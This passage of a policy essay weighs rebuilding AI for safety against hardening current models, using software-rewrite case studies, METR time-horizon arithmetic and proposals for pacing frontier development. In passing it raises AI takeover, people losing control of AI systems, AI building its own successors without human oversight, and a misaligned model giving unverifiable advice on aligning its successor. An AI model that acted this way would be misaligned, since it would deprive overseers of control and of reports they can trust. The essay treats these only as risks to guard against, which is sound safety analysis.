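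|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's System/360 and OS/360 | Kept, because new machines imitated old ones | The old computers | IBM and its customers | A rival offered a substitute | No | Late and far over budget, but lasting |
| Netscape's new browser | Partly discarded | Web standards, still changing | Netscape and AOL | A rival browser kept improving | Only some parts | Too late for Netscape, but led to Firefox |
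| Mac OS X | Bought with NeXTSTEP | Existing Mac programs | Apple and software makers | Stayed available | No, but old programs still ran | Success after more than four years |
| Deep learning for images and translation | Relearned from similar examples | Contest scores and human ratings | Developers | Fell behind | One language pair at a time | Rapid success |
| IPv6 | Mostly kept | Published standard | Every network | Address sharing extended its life | Yes, but networks must run both | About half of users after 30 years |
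| Named Data Networking | Routing methods needed redesign | Prototypes and trials | Every network | Content delivery networks improved it | Possible on top of IP | Research use |
| SCION for Swiss banks | Banks' own systems stayed | Ordinary IP at each gateway | The banks and SIX | Due to close | Bank by bank | Success after about ten years |
| HACMS aircraft | Old parts stayed until replaced | Short formal rules | DARPA | Stood still | Yes | Red teams could not take control |
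| Rust in Android | Left in the old code | Compiler's memory rules | Google | Improved too | Yes, for new code | Memory flaws' share fell by about three-quarters |
| Bun | Translated file by file | Nearly 1.4 million checks | Anthropic | Barely changed in 11 days | No | Success, with some regressions |

In most of the successes, whoever wanted the new system could also decide to install it. Google and Bun's owner controlled their own code, and SIX could close the banks' old network. IPv6 and Named Data Networking needed thousands of independent networks to adopt them, and each network could get much of the benefit by patching the old system. Control wasn't enough for Netscape, because its users could switch to another browser while they waited for the rewrite.

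The successful projects also kept what the old system had learned or, in the case of deep learning, relearned it from examples.

Replacing parts one at a time helped, but some projects succeeded without it. Bun had tests thorough enough to catch most mistakes, and Apple's customers could restart their computers in the old system if they had problems with the new one.

These cases are not a random sample, and several of the success stories come from people who built the new system. Ten cases are also too few to separate the causes, because five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and projects with good tests often had a single owner as well. A designer can use the pattern to see what to worry about, but not to estimate the odds of success.

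### How AI differs

A designer of safer AI can't copy Bun's method, because there is no conformance suite for good behaviour. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The existing AI also can't serve as the standard, the way the old program did for Bun, because a safer AI has to behave differently from it in some situations, many of which nobody has thought to test.

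Tests of ability are better, but a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results. A new design could therefore match today's models on benchmarks and still disappoint customers. To replace a general model, it would have to be safer and also good at programming, research, writing and much else, while seL4 only had to do a kernel's few jobs at about the usual speed.

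Most software failures are also reversible, but some AI failures may not be. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A browser company can live with that if each failure takes a week to repair. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not use what they had learned from the failure. This counts against relying on patches, because developers usually write them after something has gone wrong. It also counts against switching quickly to an untried design, which will have its own undiscovered faults.

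Governments can force a switch that a market would never make, but lawmakers would first need a better design to require, and a national law doesn't bind developers abroad. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) doubts that enough regulation will come in time, even though the companies are asking for it.

### How far the incumbent moves

METR tracks AI progress with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

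27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

| Length of the rebuild | Doublings | Incumbent's horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, like Bun's port | 0.1 | 29 hours |
| 18 months | 5 | About 860 hours |
| 3 years | 10 | About 27,600 hours |
| 43 months, like Mozilla 1.0 | About 12 | More than 100,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 860 hours is about five months of one person's work, and 27,600 hours is nearly 14 years. A team that spent 18 months building a model equal to today's best would finish with a model whose horizon was 1/32 that of the best model at that time.

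This arithmetic illustrates how fast a target can move, but it would make a poor forecast, partly because small errors compound. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. Even so, a doubling time 10 per cent longer would reduce the three-year figure to about 15,000 hours, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 60,000. The starting point is also uncertain, because a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low.

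Multiplying task length by the same factor also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so models got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. No model has yet gone from 27 hours to 860, so nobody knows how hard that step is.

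Real work is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI says that when its staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46 per cent of them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on such work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores on one index into METR's hours, but the gap is large.

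A lower starting point alone gives a rebuild little extra time. If the true horizon is 3 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 27 hours in about 11 months, and the race will then look as it does in the table. Slower growth would matter much more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

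A narrow safety component doesn't have to match the frontier. A proof checker works equally well whether the AI that wrote the proof has a horizon of one hour or 10,000 hours. The compartments on the HACMS helicopter worked without any analysis of the programs inside them. A guardrail that judges what an agent is trying to do, as LawZero's Predictor would, has to stay closer to the frontier. If it could reliably judge agents with up to four times its own horizon, it could lag the frontier by up to two doublings, or about seven months.

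### AI labour on both sides

The AI that improves existing models can also help build their replacements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

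A rebuild gains on the incumbent only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up frontier research. Let T be the time the rebuild would take without AI, a the factor by which AI speeds it up, and D the incumbent's doubling time. The number of doublings before the rebuild is finished is

n = T / (a × D)

If the rebuild takes 36 months with no help from AI, the incumbent's horizon doubles 10 times and grows about a thousandfold. If AI makes the rebuild four times faster, it takes nine months, and the horizon doubles 2.5 times and grows less than sixfold. But if AI also halves the incumbent's doubling time to 1.8 months, the horizon doubles five times in those nine months and grows 32-fold.

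AI can probably help a great deal with the coding and proving parts of a rebuild, as it did for Bun. It is weaker at producing a good set of tests, which is what safer AI lacks most. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and models may soon improve at both. For now, a team that relied on AI to decide what safe behaviour means would be using it where it is least reliable.

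Computing power could be another limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop extra AI labour from speeding up research, but still thinks a shortage could slow research later. It would probably slow a small organisation with a new design sooner than a company with far more chips.

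The time available may also be short. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecast moved this much after one report, so it could easily move again. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If either date is about right, AI will be doing much of AI research before a three-year rebuild started now is finished.

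### Slowing the frontier

A rebuild would have more time if existing models improved more slowly, and the people building them have started asking for that. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for a way to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

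Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model.
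3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding or control.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Developers would slow down enough to manage the risks, without stopping altogether.

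Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

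*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what such measures would achieve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's own proposal, which would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable and have auditors verify the figures.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it would delay |
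|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

All but the last figure are medians with wide uncertainty, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. Six weeks gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, so the next training run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Slowing capabilities was only part of the purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

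A full year would help a rebuild much more. If it removed 12 months of the incumbent's growth during an 18-month rebuild, the incumbent's horizon would reach 86 hours by the end instead of 860. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

### Arguments about pacing

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry has some merit for anyone who wants to replace current models, because a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer such as LawZero. The rules would therefore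 need to avoid protecting incumbents from safer competitors.

Others doubt that the companies will slow down much. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. Neither offered evidence, and an outside audit of Anthropic's computing would be a better way to find out.

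Westover objects to a different version of pacing, in which a company may proceed as long as it can argue that its next model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve weak arguments.

Competition with China is the most common reason for not slowing down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America stopped for an 18-month rebuild while China continued, it could lose that lead. But the lead might shrink by less than a month for each month America stopped. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would slow down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US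 Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which would let it speed up again. That argument depends on export controls continuing to work.

People also disagree about what pacing means. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but complains that nobody has defined how this would work. He thinks pausing and then having to resume from a worse position would be a blunder.

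### Four strategies

OpenAI wants to keep improving current models and have them help design what comes next. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, and that people should supervise its work. Amodei's plan is similar but puts more weight on careful management, which he believes can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

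This strategy makes the best use of AI's progress, and a small checker can catch many of the AI's mistakes in proofs and code. The strategy is much riskier for questions without such a check. If a misaligned model recommends a way to align its successor, reviewers may have no independent way to tell whether it works.

Public money can support both hardening and rebuilding. Britain already pays for some of each through its AI Security Institute and ARIA, while Canada and Germany support LawZero. Bengio says LawZero lacks time and people, and he has asked researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies. Their departure would speed up the rebuild but leave fewer people to harden the models the public uses now.

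Safety research needs not only money but also chips that companies use for other things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from customers to safety research allows more safety work without changing when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better services. In Gan's main example, a company that takes the computing from customers early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. Gan also assumes that more safety research reliably reduces the danger, which a pessimist about deep learning would dispute.

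ARIA's programme, which now verifies ordinary software instead of AI controllers, comes closest to replacing parts in stages. Engineers could begin with components that have short specifications, such as firewalls, sandboxes and proof checkers. They could then add an independent guardrail, and replace the learned core only if somebody found a better one. As with Fowler's strangler pattern, each finished stage would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the core causes the most concern, and engineers can't yet separate its weights into parts to replace one at a time.

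Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The goal is for no one to build existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which Lifland expects to take many years. If China refused and seemed determined to race, America would resume research and development as slowly as it could without losing. MIRI has drafted its own international agreement, called Plan S. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

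A halt would solve the problem of timing, since a rebuild could take ten years and still compete with the same models. Governments would still have to decide when to end the halt. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks and the ability to make new systems safe. An agreement to stop provides only the restraint. Without a good way to evaluate a new design, governments might approve one that was no safer than today's models, or keep the halt in place after researchers had found a safer one.
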